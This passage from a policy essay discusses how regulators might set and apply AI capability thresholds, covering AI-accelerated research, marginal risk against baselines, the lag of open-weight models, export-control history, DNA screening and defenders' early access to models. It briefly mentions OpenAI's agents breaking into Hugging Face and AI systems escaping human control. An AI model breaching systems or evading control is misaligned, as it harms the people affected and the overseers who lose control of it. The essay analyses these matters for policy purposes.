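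*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. If AI caused 80% of the increase in pace from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. That could still satisfy Anthropic's policy, which requires only that AI be a substantial cause of the doubling.

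None of these estimates comes close to the fivefold trigger. Under the rule based on accumulated gain, a year at 1.9 times the normal pace adds about 11 extra months of progress, just short of the 12 required. But the confidence interval runs from 6 months to nearly 22, so a regulator couldn't be sure whether Anthropic had reached the threshold.

Models can speed up AI research without being able to replace researchers. Anthropic says that its Mythos 5.2 model doesn't seem close to replacing its research staff. A model that rarely has good original ideas can still write code and run experiments for a researcher who has them. METR's estimate covers mostly tasks with clear answers.

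A regulator could test whether models can invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they have not seen. But AI research could accelerate greatly before any model passes, and a regulator that waited for a pass before acting could miss this. Looking only at the rate of progress might also lead the regulator to conclude wrongly that researchers were nearly redundant.

### Acting on a forecast

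On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it had met its threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had observed from current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the filing with two earlier versions. In the October version, Anthropic warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. In the 2 November version, it added that this had happened before.

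This is a good argument for letting forecasts count. But as Zinner points out, Anthropic didn't specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. Outsiders can't check such a forecast even after the event. A regulator could require companies to file forecasts in advance, giving a range of index scores for their next models and the dates they expect to reach those scores. If a company's models repeatedly beat its forecasts, the regulator would know to adjust the next forecast upwards.

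If forecasting fast progress brought heavy duties, companies would have a reason to forecast slow progress. Anthropic's declaration had fairly mild consequences. Its policy calls for recording critical AI development work, using AI to look for security threats from staff and AI systems, testing its models' alignment systematically, and publishing risk reports with outside review. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". None of the company's plans requires it to slow the research, which some recent bills would require.

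As with cyber capabilities, a regulator doesn't need proof that a model speeds up AI research to require better security, more record-keeping and closer outside scrutiny. A forecast is weaker grounds for stopping research, especially when it comes from the company or its competitors. Before stopping research, a regulator should want at least some observed acceleration, confirmed by people with access to the company's internal data.

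### Evidence the public cannot see

METR had such access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said it did so because the confidential details could help its competitors speed up. Anthropic has a commercial interest in secrecy, but its reason also has some merit, because publishing a faster way to do AI research could cause the acceleration that the threshold is meant to detect.

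Redaction can also make a public account more reassuring than the private one. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was also just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

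In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold. Readers of the public report could not have known how close the decision was.

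A regulator can act on secret evidence if its own staff, or evaluators it trusts, can examine the original data. It should then publish its estimate, the range of uncertainty and a description of what it has withheld. METR's agreement with Anthropic allowed some of this disclosure, since METR could say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. The regulator should also check that a company's public summary doesn't overstate the confidence expressed in the private one. Access to the original data would not remove all disagreement, because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

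Regulators must also make this access compulsory. Anthropic invited METR in (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), but a company that was speeding up even faster could decline to invite anyone.

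## When similar capabilities are already available elsewhere

A company whose model has crossed a threshold can still argue that safeguards would achieve little, because attackers can get the same help from a rival's model. The argument is about marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists through other models and tools:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk without it

The second term, the baseline, depends on which other tools the comparison includes, and that choice can determine whether a model looks dangerous.

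### Three baselines

A regulator can compare a new model with a world without AI, with the tools available in a fixed year, or with everything available today. Anterola and colleagues used a world without AI as the baseline for their cybercrime estimate, and they note that Google DeepMind's cyber threshold also uses a world "without generative AI" as its baseline. OpenAI's biological threshold uses the tools available in 2021.

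Suppose novices make 10,000 attempts to create a known biological weapon and always use the best tool they can get. The table shows how many succeed with and without a new model. (These figures are invented.)

| Baseline | Successes without the model | Successes with the model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 110 | 11-fold |
| Tools of 2021 | 11 | 110 | 10-fold |
| Everything available today | 100 | 110 | 10% |

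The new model clearly gives the "meaningful" help that OpenAI's threshold describes when it is compared with the tools of 2021. Compared with today's tools, the same model adds 10% for the same attackers, and a company could reasonably say that this isn't meaningful.

OpenAI also uses 2021 as a baseline when choosing which dangers to track. One criterion is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way without frontier AI, using existing tools such as those available in 2021. A danger therefore stays on the list even if every rival's model also poses it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European law, repeats the 2021 baseline for biology.

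OpenAI's cyber thresholds don't specify a baseline. The High threshold covers a model that "removes existing bottlenecks" to large-scale attacks. Read literally, that part of the definition would cover only the first model to remove a bottleneck, because the bottleneck would no longer exist when the second model arrived. OpenAI has not read it that way, but a legislator who copied the wording would need to add a baseline year.

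A baseline of what is available today has a similar flaw, because it puts the whole burden on the first company to reach a capability and none on the companies that copy it. A baseline fixed at a particular year treats them all alike, but it gets harder to test against as time passes. For example, researchers running an uplift trial can't easily give the comparison group the internet as it was in 2021, even if they can keep that group from using chatbots.

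### What company policies allow

OpenAI and Anthropic both have clauses about rivals. These affect which safeguards a company applies, or whether it goes ahead, but not the threshold itself.

OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Even when OpenAI does not invoke this clause, its Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient.

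The last condition is weak on its own. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of misuse and a careless rival's stop 20%, OpenAI could drop to 25% and still be the more protective company. The clause therefore relies mainly on the condition about overall risk, and the framework does not define "meaningfully". The clause may also change soon. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI considered the framework a poor fit for the systems it was building. Two weeks later, the company was still using the framework to classify Astra.

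Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) deals with marginal risk mainly through procedure. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that competitors pose the same risk anyway, it must publish what it knows about their models and safeguards and explain how the comparison affected its decision. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must both approve the risk report. Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it without them.

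Anthropic also makes some promises that depend on its competitors. The promises that involve a delay apply only to models that cross its threshold for automated research, which the company says it has met.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and no competitor will have one soon | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
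| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table does not cover a close race in which at least one competitor has weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a delay in that case, but it has not promised one. This is probably the most likely situation, and it is where a binding rule would matter most.

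Anthropic's reason is that if a careful developer pauses alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of AI development. Google DeepMind takes a related view, quoted by Anterola and colleagues, that its framework protects society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Williams and Freund think it is better for Anthropic to be honest about this than to retain promises it would break, but they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

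The availability of similar capabilities elsewhere is a better reason for a company to relax safeguards than for a regulator to do so. A company can't stop its rivals, so it has to take their models as given, but a regulator can impose the same safeguards on every developer in its jurisdiction. It should therefore consider what would happen if it restricted all of them together. It has to take other models as given only when their developers are abroad.

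### The argument for a higher threshold

If anyone can download a free model that gives attackers all the help a new model would, restricting the new model stops no attacks but hinders scientists and people who defend computer systems. The regulator should therefore raise the threshold to the next capability that is not freely available.

This conclusion follows from four assumptions, each of which can be false: the free model is as capable as the new one, it is as easy and cheap for attackers to use, no safeguards block them, and the regulator cares only about the effect of this one restriction.

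Similar test scores are weak evidence that two models are equally useful to attackers. The largest open-weight models need far more memory than a personal computer has, so a user must rent hardware or find a company that will run the model. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 criminals can manage this and 10,000 could use a well-designed app with the same abilities. Releasing the app without safeguards would then make the capability available to ten times as many people. Companies also have a reason to exaggerate how close the free alternatives are. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was significantly less capable than the best closed American models.

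Cost also supports the argument. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that open models are much cheaper to run than closed ones. In a controlled test described by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the newer GLM-5.3 used fixes that had not yet reached users to write working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. But a new model with the same capability could still add a lot of risk by being cheaper. If it could do the same work for $100, a criminal with $10,000 could attack 100 targets instead of ten.

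Safeguards matter most when the rival model is closed. Astra's release did not give everyone access to its full cyber abilities, because OpenAI blocks most dangerous requests and restricts the most advanced functions. If a rival's safeguards stop 95 of every 100 would-be attackers, an equally capable model without safeguards makes the capability available to 20 times as many of them. A regulator should therefore count a capability as available only to the extent that attackers can use it. OpenAI's clause follows this principle, since it applies only when the rival lacks comparable safeguards. Open-weight models usually meet that condition because users can remove their safeguards.

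The total risk rises as the number of models grows, even if all of them have equally good safeguards. If each of ten companies independently has a 5% chance of leaving a serious gap in its safeguards, an attacker who can try all ten models has about a 40% chance of finding at least one gap.

The argument for a higher threshold also tends to consider only attackers' access to substitutes. If attackers can turn to a free model, so can many legitimate users, such as hospitals, and restricting the new model harms them less. A regulator who overlooks this exaggerates the case for a higher threshold. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in.

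### Fifteen steps of 5%

A model's marginal risk can be zero even when the model is part of a serious problem. Suppose two companies release identical models on the same day, and either one alone would enable 50 extra attacks a year. Withdrawing only one would prevent no attacks, because attackers would use the other. Each company can truthfully say that its model adds no risk beyond what its rival's model already poses, yet withdrawing both would prevent all 50 attacks.

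Small additions to risk also build up. Suppose existing AI models together pose 100 units of risk, and developers take turns releasing models that each add 5% to the current total. After 15 releases, the total has more than doubled to 100 × 1.05¹⁵, or about 208. Yet every developer could say that its own model added only a little.

| Releases | Each adds 5% of the current total | Each adds 5% of the original total |
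|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 128 | 125 |
| 10 | 163 | 150 |
| 15 | 208 | 175 |
| 30 | 432 | 250 |

One reply is to fix the baseline, so that each developer measures its 5% against the original 100 units. The last column shows that this slows the growth but doesn't stop it. A fixed baseline keeps risk from accumulating only if the regulator compares the total current risk with it, instead of assessing each release separately.

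That amounts to a cap on total risk. With a cap of 120 units, the first three releases in the middle column are acceptable, but the fourth is not, because it brings the total to 121.6. The fourth developer will object, correctly, that its model is no worse than the others. A regulator could avoid rewarding the developers that released first by requiring all four to strengthen their safeguards until the total fits under the cap.

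A cap on total risk is much harder to apply to models outside the regulator's reach. If foreign open-weight models alone exceed the cap, the total will stay above it even if the regulator forbids every domestic release. The regulator could still forbid releases that add to the risk, but the excess would mainly be a reason to spend more on defence. Estimates of the total are also at least as uncertain as estimates for single models.

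Defenders of marginal risk can fairly argue that the steps may not add up this way. If each new model replaces an older one that attackers stop using, 15 releases may leave the total risk about where it was. But a developer who relies on this argument should have to show that attackers are switching models rather than increasing in number. A workable compromise is to use a fixed baseline to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and current conditions to decide which safeguards would still help. OpenAI's biological threshold and its clause about rivals already combine in roughly this way.

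### How far behind open-weight models are

Safeguards on closed models can keep a capability from attackers only until an open-weight model also has it. In 2026, several groups estimated how long open-weight models take to match the capabilities of closed ones.

| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (best overall) | 93 days |
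| Raschka, 3 December | General | Amazon Ergo (best American) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, average since January | General | The best at each time | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, testing a June model | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of each open model by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score on an index of general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. The lag depends partly on the day it is calculated. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days, because no better open model had appeared.

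Epoch AI's average is less sensitive to the date. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months, so the general gap does not seem to be closing. In cybersecurity the evidence is mixed. AISI found that the lag, which was 6 to 10 months for earlier models, had narrowed. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a different measure and a newer model, and put the lag at the upper end of AISI's new range.

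In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as a closed model from four months earlier on short, narrow tasks, but matched one from seven months earlier on simulated attacks with many steps. A threshold based on complete attacks may therefore work for longer than one based on separate skills.

Astra came out on 3 September 2026. If open-weight models continue to trail by four to seven months in cyber capabilities, one with similar abilities will appear between January and April 2027. The safeguards on Astra would then have given defenders a few months to find and repair flaws. A regulator that took two months to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold could use up half of a four-month lag, which is another reason to apply provisional safeguards during the investigation.

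These estimates leave out unreleased models, and Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company keeps a model private for three months before release, a threshold that applies from the end of training can protect the weights during those months too. The estimates also provide little evidence about biology, where an open-weight model with good test scores might still be poor at guiding laboratory work.

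A regulator can lengthen the lag by also applying the threshold to the open-weight developers within its reach. On Raschka's figures, the best American open model was about three months behind the best Chinese one. An American law that blocked open-weight releases at the level of Kimi K3.1 Pro would have done little to keep that level of capability from attackers in December 2026, because they could already download Kimi. Blocking models above that level could still help, at least until a foreign developer released one. A decision to allow a release is hard to correct, since nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

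### Supercomputers, 1995 to 2002

The US government faced a similar problem with fast computers, which can help design nuclear weapons and break codes. It controlled their export with a threshold measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and kept raising it as ordinary machines became faster. The table shows the speed above which exporters needed a licence to sell to civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

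| Announced | Threshold (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The threshold rose 27-fold in a little over six years, and most of the increase came in the last 18 months.

Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart set out the reasoning behind such changes in *Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford study for the US government. They looked for two limits that a threshold must fall between to work. The lower is the speed of the fastest computers that a government can't realistically control, because they are small, cheap, easy to upgrade and sold by many dealers. The upper is the lowest speed that a dangerous use requires.

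Suppose one military use needs 3,000 MTOPS and another needs 20,000, while anyone can buy a machine that reaches 7,000. Export controls can no longer prevent the first use, but a threshold between 7,000 and 20,000 can still help prevent the second. Raising the threshold from 3,000 to 7,000 would be sensible, but would not mean the first use had become harmless.

The same test works for AI, with the best open-weight model as the lower limit for thresholds. If such a model can guide novices through making a known pathogen, restricting closed models can no longer keep novices from getting that help. A threshold for helping experts create new pathogens could still be worth enforcing if no open-weight model has reached it.

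The National Defense Authorization Act for 1998 required the president to justify a higher threshold in a report covering the foreign availability of the machines it would free from controls, their potential military uses, and the effect of those uses on national security. In practice the government paid more attention to availability. The General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, found in 1998 that the Stanford study lacked empirical support for its conclusion that the machines were uncontrollable. In 1999 it reported that the president's justification for that year's increase had not fully addressed the legal requirements.

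By the end of 2000, the auditors considered the whole system ineffective, because buyers could link many slower, uncontrolled computers into one fast one. In much the same way, cheap supporting software let weaker AI models match Claude Mythos on Booz Allen's hacking test. A regulator who wants to know which capabilities are freely available should therefore test open-weight models with the best tools and in combination, as an attacker would use them.

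### The 2025 rule on exporting model weights

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department included a version of this test in an AI export rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, with an exception for many transfers to companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries and territories. It exempted published weights, as well as closed models less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model, even if those closed models exceeded the compute threshold.

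The control would therefore have stopped applying to closed models as open models matched them. Suppose that the rule had still been in force in late 2026, that the Claude models had exceeded the compute threshold, and that the government had used Raschka's index to measure power. The control would have covered Claude Fable 5.1 for about 64 days, until Kimi K3.1 Pro came out at the same level. It would still have covered Claude Fable 5.2 in early December, because that model scored 368 to Kimi's 337.

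An exemption like this makes sense for weights, because a foreign buyer or a thief gains little from a closed model that is no better than one they can download. It would be riskier as a rule for public access, because a well-designed service can attract attackers who would never run a downloaded model. It also uses only the lower of the Stanford study's two limits. One open-weight release anywhere would lift the control on every weaker model, without requiring anyone to assess what those models could be used for.

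This approach was never tested. No public model had passed 10^26 operations when the rule was issued, and most of its requirements were due to begin on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. The department objected to the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with countries placed in a lower tier, not to the clause about open-weight models.

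## How society's defences change the danger of a capability

A regulator that can't keep a capability away from attackers can still reduce the harm they do with it. Societal resilience is society's ability to prevent, withstand and repair harm from a capability that people have access to. A more resilient society can allow a model that would be too dangerous elsewhere, as in the earlier example of two societies with different hospital defences.

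### Avoiding, defending and remedying

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces harm from AI through five steps. A developer creates a capability, people get access to it, someone uses it dangerously, the use does some initial harm, and wider damage follows. Capability thresholds act on the first two steps. The paper uses "adaptation" for measures that act on the last three. It takes the term from climate policy, where adaptation means preparing for a warmer world, as distinct from cutting emissions.

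In one of their examples, a criminal uses a model to write emails that trick staff at an arms manufacturer into giving away access to its files. The criminal then sells the designs to a foreign government. Society can intervene at three points:

- Avoidance makes people less likely to attempt the attack. The company can make its employees' names and contact details harder to find, and the state can prosecute offenders. (Punishment comes after the crime, but it belongs here because its main effect is to deter.)
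- Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed. The company can train its staff, flag suspicious emails, and let only a few people open sensitive files, each with a colleague's approval.
- Remedy limits the damage after a successful attack. The company can keep false documents among the real ones, and the government can make it less attractive for staff with unwritten know-how to go and work for the buyer.

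Avoidance, defence and remedy roughly match the three factors in expected harm: the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $5 million, for a total of $100 million. If each kind of measure halves its factor, the total falls to $12.5 million (500 × 1% × $2.5 million). A single measure would have to stop seven in eight attacks to achieve the same reduction. Using three also means that society keeps some protection if one fails.

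Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to keep adapting, which means identifying new risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring whether they worked. By this definition, a country with excellent defences against this year's models is not resilient if it takes five years to build the next set. They cite smoking as a discouraging precedent, because effective measures against it came decades after its harms were widely understood.

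### Changes that make the same model more or less dangerous

A model's danger can change after its release even if nobody alters the model.

| Change in society | Main effect | Danger of a fixed capability |
|---|---|---|
| DNA companies screen orders and customers | Lower chance of success | Falls |
| Software owners repair flaws faster | Lower chance of success | Falls |
| Authorities detect outbreaks or intrusions earlier | Less harm per success | Falls |
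| More people want to attack | More attempts | Rises |
| Organisations connect AI to more critical systems | More harm per success | Rises |
| Police, courts and regulators become weaker | All three terms get worse | Rises |

The changes in the lower half of the table are awkward for a regulator because a decision to allow a release may depend on conditions that later disappear. If a war produces many more willing attackers, a developer that runs a model on its own servers can tighten access, but nobody can do that for downloadable weights. A regulator should therefore write down what it assumed about society when it set a threshold, so that its successors know when to review the threshold.

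### Screening in the four-stage attack

Companies that make DNA to order can screen each order by comparing it with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and checking who the customer is. In the earlier example of a four-stage biological attack, suppose screening cuts the chance of completing the second stage, getting the materials, from 0.2 to 0.05. With the model's help, the whole attack's chance of success would then fall from 2.9% to 0.7% (0.9 × 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.2).

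Suppose the regulator will tolerate a success rate of up to 1.5%. The model is over this limit without screening but well under it with screening. Dividing 1.5% by the chance of getting materials gives the highest acceptable chance of completing the other three stages, which is in effect the capability threshold.

| Chance of getting materials | Highest acceptable chance of completing the other three stages | Success with this model | Success with a model that makes plan and procedure certain |
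|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.5% | 2.9% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 15% | 1.4% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 30% | 0.7% | 1% |

This model gives attackers a 14.4% chance of completing the other three stages, so halving the chance of getting materials is just enough to make the model acceptable. In the last row, even a model with perfect knowledge stays within the limit. The regulator could then disregard explanations and set its threshold at models that substantially improve people's laboratory skills.

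The result depends heavily on whether attackers can get round the screening. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) sets out targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a non-profit organisation. The targets are for more than 80% of providers of synthetic DNA and desktop synthesis machines to screen orders and customers, and for 90% of providers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. If 80% of providers screen and each of those catches 90% of dangerous orders, a single dangerous order placed with a random provider gets through 28% of the time. If the original chance of getting materials falls in proportion, it drops from 0.2 to about 0.056, and the whole attack succeeds 0.8% of the time.

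However, an attacker who can try three providers gets at least one order through 63% of the time, which brings the success rate back up to 1.8%, over the limit. Reporting suspicious orders therefore matters as much as the detection rate, because it may stop an attacker from trying again after the first refusal. So does keeping attackers uncertain about which providers might let an order through, a measure that Monrad and colleagues include among their targets.

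### What experts expected in 2025

The figures in that example are invented, but experts have estimated how far such measures could reduce the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 generalists with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Respondents estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, and how that probability would change if AI had particular capabilities, with and without protective measures.

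| Scenario | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with AI safeguards and mandatory DNA screening | 0.4% |

In the influenza scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the risk, and the protective measures remove 0.85 of those points. Assuming an epidemic would kill exactly 100,000 people, the measures would reduce the added deaths from 950 to 100 a year on average.

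Screening accounts for only part of this, because the 0.4% also assumes that AI companies protect their models against jailbreaks and that frontier models have closed weights. With open-weight models only months behind in late 2026, the closed-weights assumption holds for a short time at most, after which limiting the danger depends more on screening.

The experts were also poor at predicting AI. Most thought no model would match the virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. A later survey found that people overestimated how well novices with AI would do at practical work. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict the result of Hong and colleagues' 2025 laboratory trial with novices. The median prediction was that 27% of the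 people with AI models would complete the core tasks, and the actual figure was 5.2%. Virologists did worst, with a median of 40%.

These errors suggest that the experts underestimated how quickly models would pass tests and overestimated how much that would help a beginner in the lab. The 1.5% figure, which is based on a test score, therefore looks less reliable than the figure for the influenza scenario, which assumes the practical ability directly.

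When Parry and colleagues told 65 of the respondents the trial's result, the median estimate of the risk in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This survey counted outbreaks that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage, including accidental releases. Before respondents saw the result, the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. Informed people in these surveys expect screening and safeguards to matter a lot, but their percentages are too uncertain for a regulator to use as a limit.

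### Adaptation buffers

Defences take time to build, so their value depends on how much warning society gets. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between the first appearance of a capability in frontier models and its wide availability. During this period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

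Toner's argument starts from the falling cost of matching any fixed level of capability. A government can track the few companies able to train the most capable model, but it can't track everyone able to train or run a model with a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, because their number keeps growing. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

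Restrictions on access can lengthen the buffer by delaying its end, and better forecasting can lengthen it by bringing its beginning forward. Toner supports limited restrictions for this purpose and opposes only the attempt to make them permanent. On this view, regulators can use a capability threshold both to trigger safeguards and to tell hospitals, software companies and health agencies when to start preparing.

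The delay between closed models and comparable open-weight ones helps only if it is longer than the time defenders need. A software company can repair a flaw in weeks. A new American policy on DNA screening, issued in November 2026, does not take full effect until October 2027. If open-weight models follow closed ones by four to seven months, that could be enough time for a well-run software company but much too little for biological defences.

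Toner admits that the approach could fail. Several new dangers might arrive at once, the necessary changes might be too difficult, or someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Toner is also less hopeful that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control, because people are used to dealing with criminals who have new tools but have never faced machines more capable than themselves.

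### Early access for defenders in 2026

Anthropic created such a buffer deliberately in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, but not to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, says these partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software within a month. Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

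Some software owners fixed flaws about as quickly as they found them. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find in a previous version. Business customers of another Anthropic tool, which used a weaker public model, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Progress was much slower in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects, and the model flagged 23,019 possible flaws, rating 6,202 of them as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those rated serious. They confirmed 90.6% as real, but only 62.4% as both real and serious. By 22 May, Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75 of them.

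Anthropic gave three explanations for the low number of patches: maintainers had had little time, they sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and they were already overworked. Some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) thought there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic would not release the details.

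The first explanation became less convincing as the year went on. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public ledger of open-source flaws had grown to 37,966 findings by November, with only 217 marked as fixed. Since September, the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

These numbers make the repairs look worse than they were. Maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about, and VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, counted only 7,349 findings as public. The 217 fixes are 3% of those, compared with 0.6% of the whole ledger. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) checked VulnCheck's figures against Anthropic's own and thinks that part of the criticism holds and part rests on a misreading. Cornelißen also points out that the ledger leaves out repairs that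 partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make privately in their own products. Those repairs may account for most of the benefit, but outsiders can't see them.

Even so, there is no good evidence that repairs to open-source software kept pace. If the lag was four to seven months from April, the buffer ended between August and November, when most of the known flaws were still unfixed. If a small project's only maintainer receives 20 serious reports and spends two weeks on each, which is the average time Anthropic gives for a patch, the work takes 40 weeks.

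More reports don't help a maintainer in this position, particularly if many are wrong. VulnCheck says the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner. A pilot by GitHub and Microsoft instead reduced thousands of AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects, according to *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026).

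A published fix can also help attackers. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises an argument by Anil Madhavapeddy that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw, such as a change to the code, into a working attack. Users therefore have less time to install each update safely, while the number of updates is rising.

It is unclear whether attackers have benefited from the backlog. VulnCheck knew of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, but of only two that anyone had exploited. This may mean that defenders fixed the flaws before attackers used them, that most of the flaws were not worth exploiting, or that victims had not yet noticed the attacks.

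The experience shows that early access to a model speeds up the search for flaws much more than their repair. To make the buffer work, a regulator has to give defenders the model and also fund people who write, check and install repairs.

### Resilience instead of limits on models

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan go further than Toner and would make resilience the main defence. They set out the idea in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, and defend it in the institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson argues that AI, unlike earlier technologies, can develop dangerous abilities that surprise even its developers, and that this justifies stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

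Kapoor and Narayanan's first objection is that AI capabilities are difficult to contain. Controls on nuclear weapons work to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and rivals can match frontier models within months. A government that insisted on containing a capability would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could still defeat these controls, and a society that had relied on them would have no other protection.

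They also object on grounds of liberty, because limits on releases apply before any harm has occurred and burden companies and ordinary users instead of criminals. The United States made this mistake when it tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it. It later gave up most of the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

Their main evidence that resilience works comes from computer security. Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage. Society responded with better browsers, automatic testing, faster updates and rewards for people who report flaws, without restricting access to computers. Automated tools that search for flaws on a scale no human could match have been freely available for years. Defenders have gained more from these tools than attackers have, partly because defenders have better access to the systems being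 tested.

This precedent is weaker than it looks. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the transition was painful, with teenagers able to take down major websites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk this time. The best models of 2026 can also write working attacks and carry them out, which the older tools didn't do. The backlog of open-source flaws suggests that defenders' better access to their own systems has limited value if they have nobody to fix the flaws.

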